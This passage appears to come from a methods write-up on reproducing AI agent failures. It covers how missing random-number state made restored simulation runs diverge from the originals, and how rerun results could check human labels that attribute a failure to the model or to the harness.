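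A rerun can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the factor being tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original.

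These differences show that comparing restored copies only with one another is not enough. The clinic should also rerun the failed case unchanged and check that it still fails about as often as before. An exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, which leaves repeated runs as the only option. The experiment doesn't show how often such a fault would lead to a wrong label, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and none of the differences changed the final grade.

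Many recorded incidents can't be rerun, because the records lack the necessary detail or the provider has withdrawn the model. Labels for these cases remain judgements, and anyone who publishes them should say who assigned them and how well the raters agreed.

When some cases can be rerun, the results can help check the labels on the rest. The clinic could choose 50 of its failures at random, have raters label them from the records, and compare those labels with the rerun results. If the raters usually called a failure "model" when repairing the harness would have fixed it, the clinic would know not to trust that label elsewhere. The check would be weaker for old or poorly documented incidents, because raters would have less information about them.
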